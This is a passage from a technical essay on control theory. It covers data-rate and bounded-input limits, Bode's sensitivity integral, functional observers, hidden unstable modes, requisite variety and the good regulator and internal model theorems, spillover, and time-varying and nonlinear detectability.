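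Noise without an upper limit is harder to handle because a large disturbance eventually throws the state outside the range that the messages cover. Nair and Evans let the number of possible messages vary from step to step and showed that the average rate can then be as low as the theorem allows. Kostina and colleagues showed that if the number is fixed, the minimum is the whole part of a, plus one, where a is the product of the sizes of the unstable eigenvalues. For the plant with eigenvalues 2 and 1.5, a is 3, so the channel needs four messages, or 2 bits per step. An earlier result by Yüksel needed one more message, which had left open whether one bit is enough when a lies between 1 and 2.

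It is enough because the controller of Kostina and colleagues uses some of its bits to check whether the state is still within the expected bound. Most messages give the sign of the state, but at scheduled times a message reports the result of this check instead. If the state is outside the bound, the controller stops acting, searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state, and then resumes. A constant delay in the channel does not change the minimum, and some messages can go missing. For example, if a one-state plant triples its error at each step, four possible messages still suffice as long as a message arrives at more than about 79% of the steps, with no long gaps.

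These results assume that the device sending the messages measures the whole state, so they give the capacity needed on the line from the sensors to the controller, not how many sensors are needed. Kawan and Delvenne show that in a network of controllable linear plants, each plant needs its own minimum data rate, and a surplus at one does not make up for a shortage at another.

### When the input is too weak

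The theorem on detectability and stabilizability does not account for the limits on real inputs. Take the plant x′ = x + u, where u must stay between −1 and 1. If x is 1 or more, x + u is never negative, so no permitted input can reduce x. Likewise, if x is −1 or less, no permitted input can increase it. The controller can therefore bring x to zero only from starting values strictly between −1 and 1. With u = −1, this takes 2.3 time units from x = 0.9 and 4.6 from x = 0.99. From x = 1.01, x grows without bound even if the controller measures it exactly and acts at once.

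Stein points out that bounded control can stabilize an unstable plant only locally, meaning from starting points that are not too far off. The same is true if the limit is on how fast the input can change. The boundary depends on the growth rate. If the pump in the faulty tanks can add or remove at most 1 centimetre per hour, the operator can correct a surplus in the total only if it is below 10 centimetres. Starting from 5 centimetres, the operator has almost seven hours to act, but from 9 centimetres only about one. The difference between the levels, by contrast, settles from any starting point.

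Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, though Stein calls this interpretation of it very simplified. In that type of reactor, steam in the cooling tubes strengthens the nuclear reaction, which makes more steam. At full power other effects outweigh this feedback, but at low power the reactor is unstable, and the operating rules forbade sustained running below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident, the operators held it at 200 megawatts by withdrawing all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30. They had also disabled several automatic shutdown circuits.

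When steam began to build up, the power controller drove in all three available banks of rods at their maximum speed. Stein calls this "too little control authority, applied too slowly". He estimates from the recorded rise in power that it grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, doubling about every 0.4 seconds. The power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. The controller was responding to the right variable, but by then the rods could no longer bring the power back under control.

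### Bode's integral

Even a controller with ample authority cannot suppress every disturbance. Engineers describe what it achieves by the sensitivity |S(ω)|, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1 and does harm where it is above 1. Hendrik Bode's integral fixes the balance between the two. For a loop with one input and one output, whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

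∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π Σ Re p

where the sum is over the unstable poles. For a stable plant with a stable controller, the right-hand side is zero, so improvements at some frequencies exactly offset the deterioration at others. Unstable poles make the total positive, and the deterioration must then exceed the improvement. Stable modes, hidden or not, add nothing.

Stein reads the integral as a conservation law and calls the conserved quantity "dirt". A designer who removes dirt at one frequency has to put it at another, and an unstable plant adds more. Real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency Ω, the available bandwidth, so the dirt has to fit below Ω and can't be spread negligibly thin over an infinite range. Even if the designer spreads it evenly, |S| is e^(πp/Ω) throughout the available bandwidth.

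This explains why a long stick is easier to balance on your hand than a short one. A stick of length ℓ with its weight at the top falls at a rate of p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the smallest possible sensitivity is about 2.3 for a 1-metre stick and 5.2 for a 25-centimetre one. With sensitivities this large, a small error in the plant model or in execution can make the loop unstable.

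Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, the available bandwidth was 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second. These constraints force the peak of |S| to be at least about 1.75. Several design teams had argued over why none of them could meet the usual military safety margins. The aircraft flew under relaxed margins. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

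Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis with NASA's detailed plant models of the X-29. For a pole at 3.0517, numerical integration gave 9.5872, which matches π times the pole to every decimal place shown. Stein had attributed the available bandwidth limit of 40 to the airframe and the flight computer, but Grauer traced it to the actuators and the control law, and found that the control law had raised the figure from about 25. For a newer aircraft, the X-59, estimates of available bandwidth based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for an actual design.

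### Estimating only what the controller needs

The feedback rule u = −Kx uses the state only through Kx, which is a single number if there is one input. A functional observer estimates such a combination directly, without reconstructing the rest of the state. In the three-state plant with the gauge on x₂, the controller needs only x₁, and it can estimate that by storing one number, s:

x̂₁ = s + 4y

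s′ = x̂₁ + u − 4(x̂₁ − y)

The error in x̂₁ then decays as e^(−3t). The earlier observer for this plant stored two numbers, and an observer that estimated every state would also have to track x₃.

The quantities of interest, z = Fx, are functionally observable if the outputs and known inputs over some finite time determine them. This holds exactly when adding the rows of F to the observability matrix does not raise its rank. The observer may also have to estimate auxiliary quantities, because it can update its estimates only if their rates of change depend solely on the estimated quantities, the outputs and the outputs' rates of change. *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (2026) addresses how to find the smallest workable set of estimated quantities.

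In a large network, observing only the target states can require far fewer sensors than observing every state. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, replace the rank test with a test on a diagram in which arrows show which states influence which. If every target state influences its own rate of change, the test is whether a chain of arrows leads from each target to a sensor. In the metabolic networks they analysed, observing the full state would require sensors on 8 to 16% of all metabolites. If only a randomly chosen 1% are targets, sensors on 0.17 to 0.24% are enough. A single well-placed sensor makes 78 to 85% of the metabolites observable.

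Fewer sensors can mean more computation. In an example from Montanari and colleagues with ten states and one target, the observer has to track two numbers when there are two sensors. Removing one of the sensors leaves the target observable, but the observer then has to track seven numbers. The number of steps in their algorithm for finding the smallest observer grows as n^2.5, where n is the number of states, compared with n^4 for an earlier method. In simulations of a power grid, designing a functional observer was up to a hundred times faster than designing a full one.

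The arrow test does not require exact numbers, which engineers often lack. *Scalable Sensor Placement for Cyclic Networks with Observability Guarantees* (2025) uses the structure of water distribution networks for the same reason. But an arrow records only that one state influences another, not how strongly. A chain of weak influences passes the test, but the estimate may be as noisy as the one from the miscalibrated gauge on the tanks, which also makes the plant detectable. Montanari and colleagues note that a minimum set of sensors does not guarantee good estimates of the full state.

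Under a weaker condition, functional detectability, the estimate of z eventually converges even if the outputs do not determine z in finite time. Di Loreto and Ébérard (2025), in *On the existence of strong functional observer*, use this condition and its generalizations to state exactly when a converging estimate exists, whether or not the observer knows the inputs.

None of these conditions guarantees that the rest of the plant is safe. The one-number observer works just as well in the altered three-state plant, where x₃ grows undetected. Before limiting the estimates to a few targets, the designer must show that the remaining states settle by themselves.

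## What must be known about the parts that are not seen

It must be established without relying on the measurements that the unobservable part of a plant settles by itself, because that part does not affect them.

### Why readings are not enough

Engineers often summarize a plant by its transfer function. For an input proportional to e^(st), the plant has a response also proportional to e^(st), and the transfer function gives the ratio of output to input for each s. For the plant x′ = −x + u with y = x, the transfer function is 1/(s + 1). Its denominator is zero at the plant's eigenvalue, s = −1.

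Kalman gives the example of a plant with the transfer function (s − 2)/((s + 1)(s − 2)(s + 3)). Cancelling the common factor leaves 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)), which looks like a stable plant with two states. The real plant has three. In suitable coordinates, its equations are:

z₁′ = −z₁ + u

z₂′ = −3z₂ + u

z₃′ = 2z₃ + u

y = ½(z₁ − z₂)

Left alone, z₃ doubles every 0.35 time units, but no other state depends on it and it does not enter y. If the 2 in its equation were −2, z₃ would decay and the common factor would be s + 2, but the transfer function after cancellation would be the same. From the same starting state, the two plants give identical readings for every input, so no test of any length could tell them apart from those readings.

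Engineers ran into this problem while trying to remove instability by cancellation. According to Friedland, Kalman introduced controllability and observability to explain why this method fails even when the cancellation is perfect. An upright pendulum has the transfer function 1/((s + Ω)(s − Ω)), where Ω is the rate at which it falls. If a designer puts a compensator with the transfer function (s − Ω)/s in front of it, the product is 1/(s(s + Ω)), which contains no growing mode. The pendulum still has that mode and still falls, but the new input can no longer affect it. If the compensator came after the position gauge instead, the filtered reading would not show the fall.

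Gilbert warned in 1963 that such "hidden instabilities" can arise when engineers join subsystems they understand well. Each subsystem's transfer function may include all its modes, while that of the combined system omits some. As a simple check, Gilbert proposed that a stability analysis should include at least as many eigenvalues as the subsystems' transfer functions require in total. In Kalman's example, someone who knows that the plant has three states can see that a transfer function with two poles leaves one out. But that knowledge comes from the plant's construction, and the count does not show whether the missing mode grows.

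Detectability is a claim about the plant model. Sensor readings can support the equations for the visible part, but evidence that the hidden part decays must come from another source.

### Grounds for believing that a hidden part decays

The best evidence that an unseen state decays is often a physical law. In one of Friedland's circuits, resistors connect two capacitors to a voltage source and to each other. If the components are exactly balanced, a meter that reads the difference between the capacitor voltages does not register the voltage they share. With the source off, this hidden voltage must decay, because resistors can only turn electrical energy into heat. Its eigenvalue is therefore negative for any positive resistances and capacitances, so there is no need to measure them to know the sign. The same kind of argument applies to mechanical systems with friction.

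The argument fails if the hidden part has a source of energy. In the faulty tanks, the pipe evens out the two levels while the valves amplify any error in either. The difference between the levels shrinks only because the pipe's effect is stronger. If sediment cut the pipe to less than a twentieth of its original capacity, the difference would grow too. A physical law can also guarantee that a hidden mode does not decay. Friedland describes two carts joined by a spring, with a motor that pushes each against the other. By Newton's laws, the motor cannot change the speed of their centre of mass. Without friction, any drift of the pair continues forever, and a gauge that measures the gap between the carts does not detect it.

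A designer can also make a hidden part settle, for instance by adding an overflow pipe, or can avoid having a hidden part at all. Analog computers simulate a plant with integrators, each of which holds one state. Kalman's theorem implies that such a computer reproduces the plant's response without any redundant part only if it uses the fewest possible integrators. The weakness of relying on design is that the real plant may have states missing from the drawings.

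An engineer could inspect the real plant by hanging a temporary gauge in the second tank, raising the level there and checking that the difference halves in 21 minutes. That shows how the pipe behaved that day, but sediment may build up later. Slow modes are also hard to inspect. A mode that doubles every seven years grows by less than 0.03% a day, so a day's measurements with a gauge accurate to 1% cannot distinguish it from one that decays slowly.

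A periodic audit is like a gauge that reads only at intervals. Suppose only an audit reveals the total in the faulty tanks, it cannot detect errors below 0.1 centimetres, and the pump can correct surpluses only up to 10 centimetres. At a growth rate of 0.1 per hour, an error of 0.1 centimetres reaches 10 centimetres in 46 hours, so daily audits would be frequent enough but weekly ones would not. The auditor therefore needs to know an upper limit on the growth rate before choosing the interval. Regular audits can also miss a growing oscillation, because, as Kalman showed, sampling can hide an oscillation whose period matches the sampling interval. If a weekly oscillation passes through zero at one weekly audit, it passes through zero at all of them, however large it grows in between.

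A long record without failure is the weakest ground for believing that the unseen parts are stable. Kalman describes an analog computer with an unstable hidden part. Noise disturbs that part and the instability magnifies the disturbance, but nobody notices until the computer exceeds the range in which its equations hold and stops working. If a hidden mode doubles every seven years and starts at a millionth of the size that does damage, the record stays clean for about 140 years. Fifty clean years would still rule out any mode that started at that size and doubled faster than about every two and a half years.

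### Measuring, having equations and explaining

People who say that one must understand a system to correct it may mean that one must measure its current state, have equations for it, or be able to explain why it behaves as it does. The theorem's requirements differ across these three kinds of understanding, and also between the unstable and hidden parts of the system.

| | Unstable part | Hidden part |
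|---|---|---|
| Measuring its state now | It must affect the output, but an observer can calculate the individual states | Not needed |
| Having equations for it | Needed to design the controller, though rough ones may do | Needed only as far as they show that every mode decays |
| Being able to explain it | Not needed | Not needed, but an explanation may be the best evidence of decay |

A very rough model of the unstable part is sometimes enough. For the plant x′ = px + u with a sensor that measures x, the feedback u = −kx stabilizes the plant for any k above p, so the designer needs only an upper bound on p. The designer also doesn't need to know what the states represent. Kalman showed that tests started from rest determine the controllable and observable part up to a choice of coordinates. The designer can therefore fit equations to the test data and control the plant without knowing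 how it works internally.

Tests cannot do this for the hidden part. The designer of the three-state plant's controller still had to know that x₃ decays, so knowing about friction or leakage would have been more useful in the hidden part than in the part under control.

### Requisite variety

Those who think that correcting a system requires understanding it can cite three older results. The first is the law of requisite variety, by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organizations. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's short version of the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

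Suppose that any of eight disturbances can strike a system and that its regulator has four possible responses. At least two disturbances must then receive the same response. If they would lead to different outcomes under that response, the regulator cannot hold the outcome constant. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, and K is the variety that the system absorbs without help. With variety measured in bits, eight disturbances have 3 and four responses have 2. Without buffering, at least 1 bit of variety remains, which means two different outcomes. If the system itself absorbs 1 bit, four responses can be enough.

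A part that settles by itself contributes to K in the law of requisite variety, but some versions of the law leave K out. One version, which Principia Cybernetica's *Law of Requisite Variety* credits to Umpleby, requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the whole system it regulates. That is far too strict for stabilizing a linear plant, since the data rate required by the data-rate theorem depends only on the unstable modes.

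Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" and argues that treating it as an empirical truth can cause designers of controllers to miss options. The inequality does follow from counting if different disturbances need different responses, but whether they do depends on the plant. Ashby does not seem to have thought that regulation requires complete knowledge. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's 1956 textbook, the book covers regulating a system too large for anyone to know fully.

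### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, the system produces an event s with a fixed probability, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of unpredictability that is zero if the outcome is always the same.

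All the responses the best regulator uses for a given event s must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. It therefore loses nothing by keeping only one response for each s, which makes its response a function of the event, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, and conclude that model-making has gone from "optional to compulsory".

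Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can be equally successful, though "unnecessarily complex". They focus on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance before it has done any harm. For example, a cow's skin senses a stream of icy air, and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. They consider regulation that waits for an error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some variation in the outcome always remains. But an observer with feedback works this way, and it does not have to eliminate variation to make errors shrink. Low entropy is also different from safety, since a tank that always overflows has a perfectly predictable outcome.

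*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) criticizes the theorem's notion of a model, under which a regulator that simply copies s would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes s perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. The proof shows that the simplest best regulator behaves like one that first works out s and then responds to it, but not that any such calculation takes place inside the regulator. The blog post *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) reaches a similar verdict and calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

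Wentworth then repairs the theorem in two steps. If the regulator receives only partial information about the system and maximizes expected utility, the simplest best response depends only on the probabilities that this information gives to each possible state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends work on this version to systems with noise. Even here the regulator might never calculate the probabilities. Wentworth's second version shows that it must store them, in some encoding, under four conditions:

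- It makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so that it has to keep some for later.
- It keeps as little as it can.
- Later information can set it so many different tasks that any difference in the probabilities would matter for at least one of them.

A controller with a single fixed task does not meet the last condition. The functional observer for the three-state plant, for instance, stores only one number. If the operators might later want to hold x₃ at some level, they would need to know more about it. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also tie the need for a model to flexibility. They do not accept a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model. Their theorem shows that agents able to pursue a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned to predict how their environment changes.

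Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what it means. They call a controller a good regulator if the controller and plant have some set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once inside. For each controller state, an observer can list the plant states that may accompany it in this set and treat the list as the controller's belief. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and reading, the new list contains every plant state that the old list and the new evidence allow.

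This theorem does not require the regulator to be optimal or simple, or to observe the whole plant. But an outside observer attributes the belief to the regulator, and the belief can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in some acceptable position and will stay in one. Because the theorem covers such cases, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

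The controller needs only a fixed assumption about a hidden state that decays. If x₃ decays and the input stays within limits, x₃ also has limits that it never leaves once it is inside them. The controller can then assume that x₃ stays there, without using readings to update that assumption. If x₃ grows, a fixed assumption of this kind soon becomes false. For unstable states that do show in the output, the controller has to keep using the readings.

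### The internal model principle

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a result about disturbances and targets that come from outside the plant. Suppose the operator of the faulty tanks uses the rule u = −1.1(x₁ + x₂), and an unnoticed inflow adds 2 centimetres per hour to the first tank. The total then changes at a rate of 2 minus its current value, in centimetres per hour, so it settles at 2 centimetres instead of zero.

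The controller can remove this error by storing a running sum z of the surplus, with z′ = x₁ + x₂, and pumping out a further 0.25z. While there is a surplus, z rises and the controller pumps out more. The plant comes to rest only when the surplus is zero and z is 8, so that 0.25z cancels the inflow. Nobody needs to measure the inflow or know its size. The stored number is an internal model of the inflow in the very limited sense that, when there is no surplus, it stays constant as the inflow does. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls daily, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of one day.

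In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states as a general result that a controller that removes the error completely, even when the parameters change slightly, must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signals. The proof assumes that the whole system is stable and that the outside source is detectable by the controller. Wonham notes that one could drop the second assumption by replacing the source with its "observable factor", the part that the controller can register.

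The principle therefore does not require the controller to contain a copy of the plant. The controller with the running sum has no description of the pipe or the valves, although its designer used one to choose the gains. The principle also does not apply if a small constant error is acceptable. Without the running sum, the total was still stable, and 2 centimetres too high might be well within the safe range.

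According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), nonlinear plants have no complete counterpart with the same guarantees. The known methods assume, among other things, that the plant's "zero dynamics", the motions that can continue inside it while the error stays at zero, are stable. Here too, the designer has to know that motions the error does not reveal will settle.

### How much of the argument survives

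These results require more knowledge than detectability does because they concern harder tasks, such as holding the outcome constant, achieving the best possible outcome or removing an error completely. None of them shows that a controller must represent the whole plant just to make errors shrink. The mathematics does not require a manager to understand every part of a system before trying to correct it.

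Every hidden mode must still decay, including those that nobody has listed. An inspector or auditor can examine only the parts that somebody has identified, but an argument from energy can also cover the others, provided that nothing in the hidden part has its own source of power. If something does, as the tanks do through their faulty valves, the engineer has to know how strongly it feeds an error and how strongly the rest of the plant damps that error.

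## When a stable hidden part still causes failure

The hidden part can cause a failure even if every hidden mode decays. It may grow substantially before it decays, or interact with a controller whose designer left it out of the model. Its coefficients may also change over time, or it may be stable only while errors are small.

### Temporary growth

Suppose the hidden part of a plant has two states:

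x₁′ = −x₁ + 100x₂

x₂′ = −2x₂

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, so this part doesn't stop the plant from being detectable. But if x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1, then x₁ = 100(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)), which rises to 25 at time 0.69 and stays above 1 until time 4.6. If x₁ is the pressure in a vessel that bursts at 10, the vessel bursts before the pressure starts to fall.

The growth comes from two modes that are nearly parallel, with proportions (1, 0) and (−100, 1). The starting state is 100 times the first mode plus the second, and their large contributions to x₁ cancel. The second mode decays faster, so the contributions soon stop cancelling. This growth can't be predicted from the eigenvalues alone, because they would be the same with any number in place of 100.

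Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, define the maximum transient growth as the largest factor by which the length of the state vector can increase, over all starting states and all times. For this pair it is 25. They bound it using the Kreiss constant,

K = max Re(s) ‖(sI − A)⁻¹‖ over all s with Re(s) > 0

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The peak lies between K and enK, where e is about 2.718 and n is the number of states. Here K is about 17.2, so the peak must lie between 17.2 and 93.

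A large Kreiss constant also means that small errors in A can move the eigenvalues a long way. If the true equation is x₂′ = 0.03x₁ − 2x₂ but the plant model omits the x₁ term, the pair has an eigenvalue of +0.30 and grows without limit. Any coefficient above 0.02 in that term makes the pair unstable.

The problem can get much worse with more states. Apkarian and Noll computed K for a standard family of test matrices in which every state decays at −1 by itself and affects a few of its neighbours with strength 1. K is about 1.2 for 10 states, 135 for 50 and 248,000 for 100. Plants that run in steps have the same problem. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that their temporary growth can be arbitrarily large even when every eigenvalue is inside the unit circle.

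As a remedy, Apkarian and Noll choose the feedback to make K small, instead of only placing the eigenvalues. Finding the best such feedback is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and they use a search that may stop at a good answer rather than the best one. But feedback from the gauges can't respond to states that don't affect the gauges. For a hidden pair, the designer has to weaken the coupling of 100, add a gauge, or limit disturbances of x₂ to 1/25 of what x₁ can tolerate.

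Each of these options requires knowing how strongly the hidden states affect one another. One sufficient check is that the sum of the squares of the states can never rise, which for this pair would require a coupling of at most √8, or about 2.8. The result depends on the units. Measuring x₂ in units a hundredth as large reduces the coupling to 1, so the pair passes the check, but the same disturbance to x₂ then counts as 100 instead of 1. The engineer should therefore scale each state by the size of error that would matter before applying the check.

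### Spillover

In *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, a report for NASA, Balas (1981) considers a proposed solar power station that would beam energy to Earth from orbit. Such a structure vibrates in very many modes, most of them with little damping. A controller that tracked them all would overload the onboard computer, and its commands might arrive so late that they made the vibration worse. The designer therefore has to use a plant model that keeps only a few modes.

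The neglected modes still contribute to the sensor readings (observation spillover), and the control forces still excite them (control spillover). Chen's (1982) thesis on flexible spacecraft credits Balas with both terms.

To see when spillover is dangerous, let r be a neglected mode that decays at rate a:

r′ = −ar + bu, y = Cx + cr

If c = 0, the mode is completely hidden. The input may excite it, but neither the other states nor the controller depends on r, so the matrix of the whole system is block-triangular, as in the proof of the separation principle, and −a remains an eigenvalue whatever the controller does. If b = 0, the same holds because the input cannot affect r. But if b and c are both nonzero, r affects the reading, the reading affects the input, and the input affects r. *Finite-dimensional output stabilization for a class of linear distributed parameter systems* (2021) identifies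 this unintended feedback loop as a possible source of instability.

Consider an unstable state x and a slow neglected mode r:

x′ = x + u

r′ = −0.01r + u

y = x + cr

A designer who ignores r chooses u = −3y and expects x to decay at −2. The slower eigenvalue of the real system depends on how r shows in the reading:

| c | Slower eigenvalue | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | r decays at its own rate |
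| −0.02 | −0.042 | r decays faster than before |
| 0.02 | +0.019 | x and r both grow |

The last plant fails because r accumulates the control action. Holding x at 1 requires a constant input of −1, which drives r towards −100. The reading then tends towards 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, which has the wrong sign. No gain k in the rule u = −ky would stabilize this plant.

The plant is still detectable and stabilizable, so the theorem guarantees that some controller works. One such controller computes r̂ from r̂′ = −0.01r̂ + u and subtracts 0.02r̂ from each reading before multiplying by −3. But the designer needs to know c fairly accurately. If the real value is 0.02 and the designer assumes 0.01, the plant is unstable again. If the designer ignores a mode that shows faintly in the reading, it can do more harm than one that doesn't show at all.

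*Improved residual mode separation for finite-dimensional control of PDEs* (2023) gives an example of a flexible beam whose controller, designed on five modes, met its performance target in the five-mode plant model but missed it once the calculation included a sixth. The remedy is to design for a target tight enough to cover the controller's effect on the neglected modes, which requires a bound on that effect. According to *Finite-dimensional output stabilization*, many earlier methods require the plant model to include "sufficiently" many modes but give no way to calculate how many.

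Balas discusses several other remedies and calls none of them a panacea. Coatings can add damping at high frequencies, and separate dampers can add it at low frequencies. Filters can remove the frequencies of the neglected modes from the readings, but they also shift the timing of the remaining signal, which can be as destabilizing as the spillover. The designer needs to know the modes' frequencies and shapes, at least at the sensors and actuators, to use these methods well. Balas warns that engineers know these poorly for large structures in zero gravity.

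Another remedy is to put each position sensor in the same place as a force actuator. *Stability robustness of a feedback interconnection of systems* (2014) shows that the neglected modes of a lightly damped structure are then stable and their frequency responses share a property called negative imaginary. A controller designed around this property needs only a limit on the neglected modes' combined response to a constant force, not the frequency of each mode.

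More sensing can help too, if the designer knows the mode shapes. In *Observer-based modal control of flexible systems using distributed sensing* (2001), high-speed video recorded the whole curve of a flexible robot arm. A filter based on the mode shapes separated the controlled modes from the rest. In the experiment, the controller quickly damped the first mode without destabilizing the others.

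### Change over time

So far the coefficients of the plant have been constant. If they change, every eigenvalue can have a negative real part at every moment while the state grows without limit. The best-known example is due to Lawrence Markus and Hidehiko Yamabe. In it, x′ = A(t)x with

A(t) = [−1 + 1.5cos²t  1 − 1.5 sin t cos t; −1 − 1.5 sin t cos t  −1 + 1.5 sin²t]

At any fixed t, the eigenvalues are (−1 ± i√7)/4, so if the coefficients stopped changing, the state would decay at a rate of 0.25. But one solution is e^(t/2)(cos t, −sin t), whose magnitude doubles about every 1.4 time units.

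Josić and Rosenbaum explain how this happens in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. With the coefficients frozen at t = 0, the square of the state's length changes at the rate x₁² − 2x₂², so a state along the x₁ axis grows at first. In the frozen plant, the state soon turns away from that direction and decays, but in the real plant the direction of growth turns with the state, so the growth never ends.

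Such growth occurs only within a range of rotation speeds, which Josić and Rosenbaum derive for any two-state plant whose coefficients rotate steadily. For the Markus–Yamabe matrix, the state can grow without limit only if a full turn takes between about 3.7 and 21 time units. Rapid decay at every frozen instant does not prevent growth. In an example by Vinograd, the frozen eigenvalues are −1 and −10, yet the state grows at a rate of 2. Conversely, every solution decays in Wu's example, even though the frozen eigenvalues are 2 and −13.

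An inspector who measures all the coefficients of a changing hidden part on one day, and computes the eigenvalues, therefore can't tell whether it is stable. Huerta and Monzón (2025), in *Detectability via observability in a nonuniform framework*, instead define detectability by what happens to an error over time. Let Φ(t, s) be the matrix that turns the estimation error at time s into the error at a later time t. The plant is uniformly exponentially detectable if some bounded observer gain L(t) gives

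‖Φ(t, s)‖ ≤ Me^(−β(t−s))

for all t ≥ s, with fixed constants M ≥ 1 and β > 0. The constant M limits temporary growth and β sets the rate of decay. The gain has no effect on a hidden part, so the hidden part has to satisfy a bound of this kind by itself. In a companion paper, *Reciprocal relationship between detectability and observability in a non-uniform setting* (2025), Huerta and Monzón accordingly describe uniform detectability as requiring all unobservable components to decay at a uniform exponential rate.

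In a weaker version of the condition, M is multiplied by e^(δ|s|), so errors that arise later may grow more before they decay. For example, the artificial hidden state x′ = (−1 − 0.5t sin t)x has this property. An error that arises at time π grows by a factor of 4.8 by time 2π, while one that arises at time 5π grows by a factor of about 1.4 million by time 6π. Both eventually decay to zero. The weaker version is enough to prove that errors eventually vanish, but keeping a plant within limits requires the uniform version.

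The remedy depends on what the engineer knows about the changes. If the coefficients repeat, the engineer only needs to calculate how the state changes over one cycle. In the Markus–Yamabe plant, for example, a state that starts on the x₁ axis is e^π, or about 23, times as large after 2π time units. If the engineer knows only a limit on the speed of change, keeping the changes slow can work, as it does for steady rotation. If even the speed is unknown, an energy argument may still apply. Josić and Rosenbaum note that no solution can grow if the sum of the squares of the state variables cannot rise under any of the matrices A(t).

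### Nonlinear plants

Engineers usually obtain a linear plant model by approximating the real plant near one operating point, so its eigenvalues describe only small errors. For example, if a hidden state x follows x′ = −x + x³, the cubic term is negligible near zero and x decays with eigenvalue −1. From 0.9 it still returns to zero, but from 1.1 it grows so fast that it becomes infinite at time 0.88, which is called a finite escape. In a real plant, a component breaks or saturates before then.

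Temporary growth can carry a state out of the safe region. If the first equation of the hidden pair becomes x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁³ + 100x₂, both eigenvalues of the linearization at zero are still negative. But starting x₂ at only 0.05 pushes x₁ past 1, after which it escapes. Apkarian and Noll note that this effect is well known in fluid dynamics, where strongly damped flows can amplify small disturbances until nonlinear effects make the flow unstable.

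In a linear plant, it is enough to check that the state decays whenever the reading is exactly zero. In a nonlinear one it isn't. Consider a hidden state h that the measured quantity y influences:

y′ = −y

h′ = −h + yh²

When the measured state y is zero, the hidden state h decays from any starting value. But if y starts at 0.1 and h at 25, h becomes infinite at time 0.8, by which time y has fallen to 0.045. If h starts at 15 instead, it decays. Teel and Hespanha (2004) show that a decaying disturbance can drive a state to infinity even if the terms in the state's equations grow no faster than linearly and the state decays exponentially from every starting point without the disturbance.

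In 1997 Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang introduced a stronger condition, output-to-state stability. For a plant without inputs, it requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max |y(s)| for s between 0 and t)

Here |x| is the length of the state vector. The function β increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero over time. The function γ is zero at zero and increases with the largest reading so far. Large hidden errors must therefore either fade or come with large readings. The example with yh² fails this condition because h can become infinite while y never exceeds 0.1.

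For linear plants with finitely many states, output-to-state stability is equivalent to detectability. *From detectability of abstract linear systems to exponential output-to-state stability and back* (Chen, Mironchenko and Wirth, 2026) shows that this equivalence can fail in plants with infinitely many states, such as those with delays or heat flowing through a solid. Detectability, in the sense that some observer gain makes the errors decay exponentially, still implies output-to-state stability, but an output-to-state stable plant may not be detectable. The two are equivalent again if the unstable part has finitely many states and the rest decays exponentially.

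In *Input-Output-to-State Stability*, Krichman, Sontag and Wang extend the condition to plants with inputs by adding a term for the largest input. They prove that a plant satisfies this extended condition exactly when it has a "norm-estimator", a calculation from the inputs and outputs whose result eventually bounds the size of the state. For example, if a hidden state h follows h′ = −h + y, the calculation p′ = −p + |y| works because any excess of |h| over p decays at least as fast as e^(−t). The operator then has a limit on the hidden state without knowing its value. To estimate the value, an observer needs a stronger version of the condition that compares pairs of trajectories.

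Krichman and colleagues also prove that the condition holds exactly when the plant has a kind of stored energy V, which is zero only at zero, grows without limit as the state does, and satisfies

V′ ≤ −σ₁(|x|) + σ₂(|y|) + σ₃(|u|)

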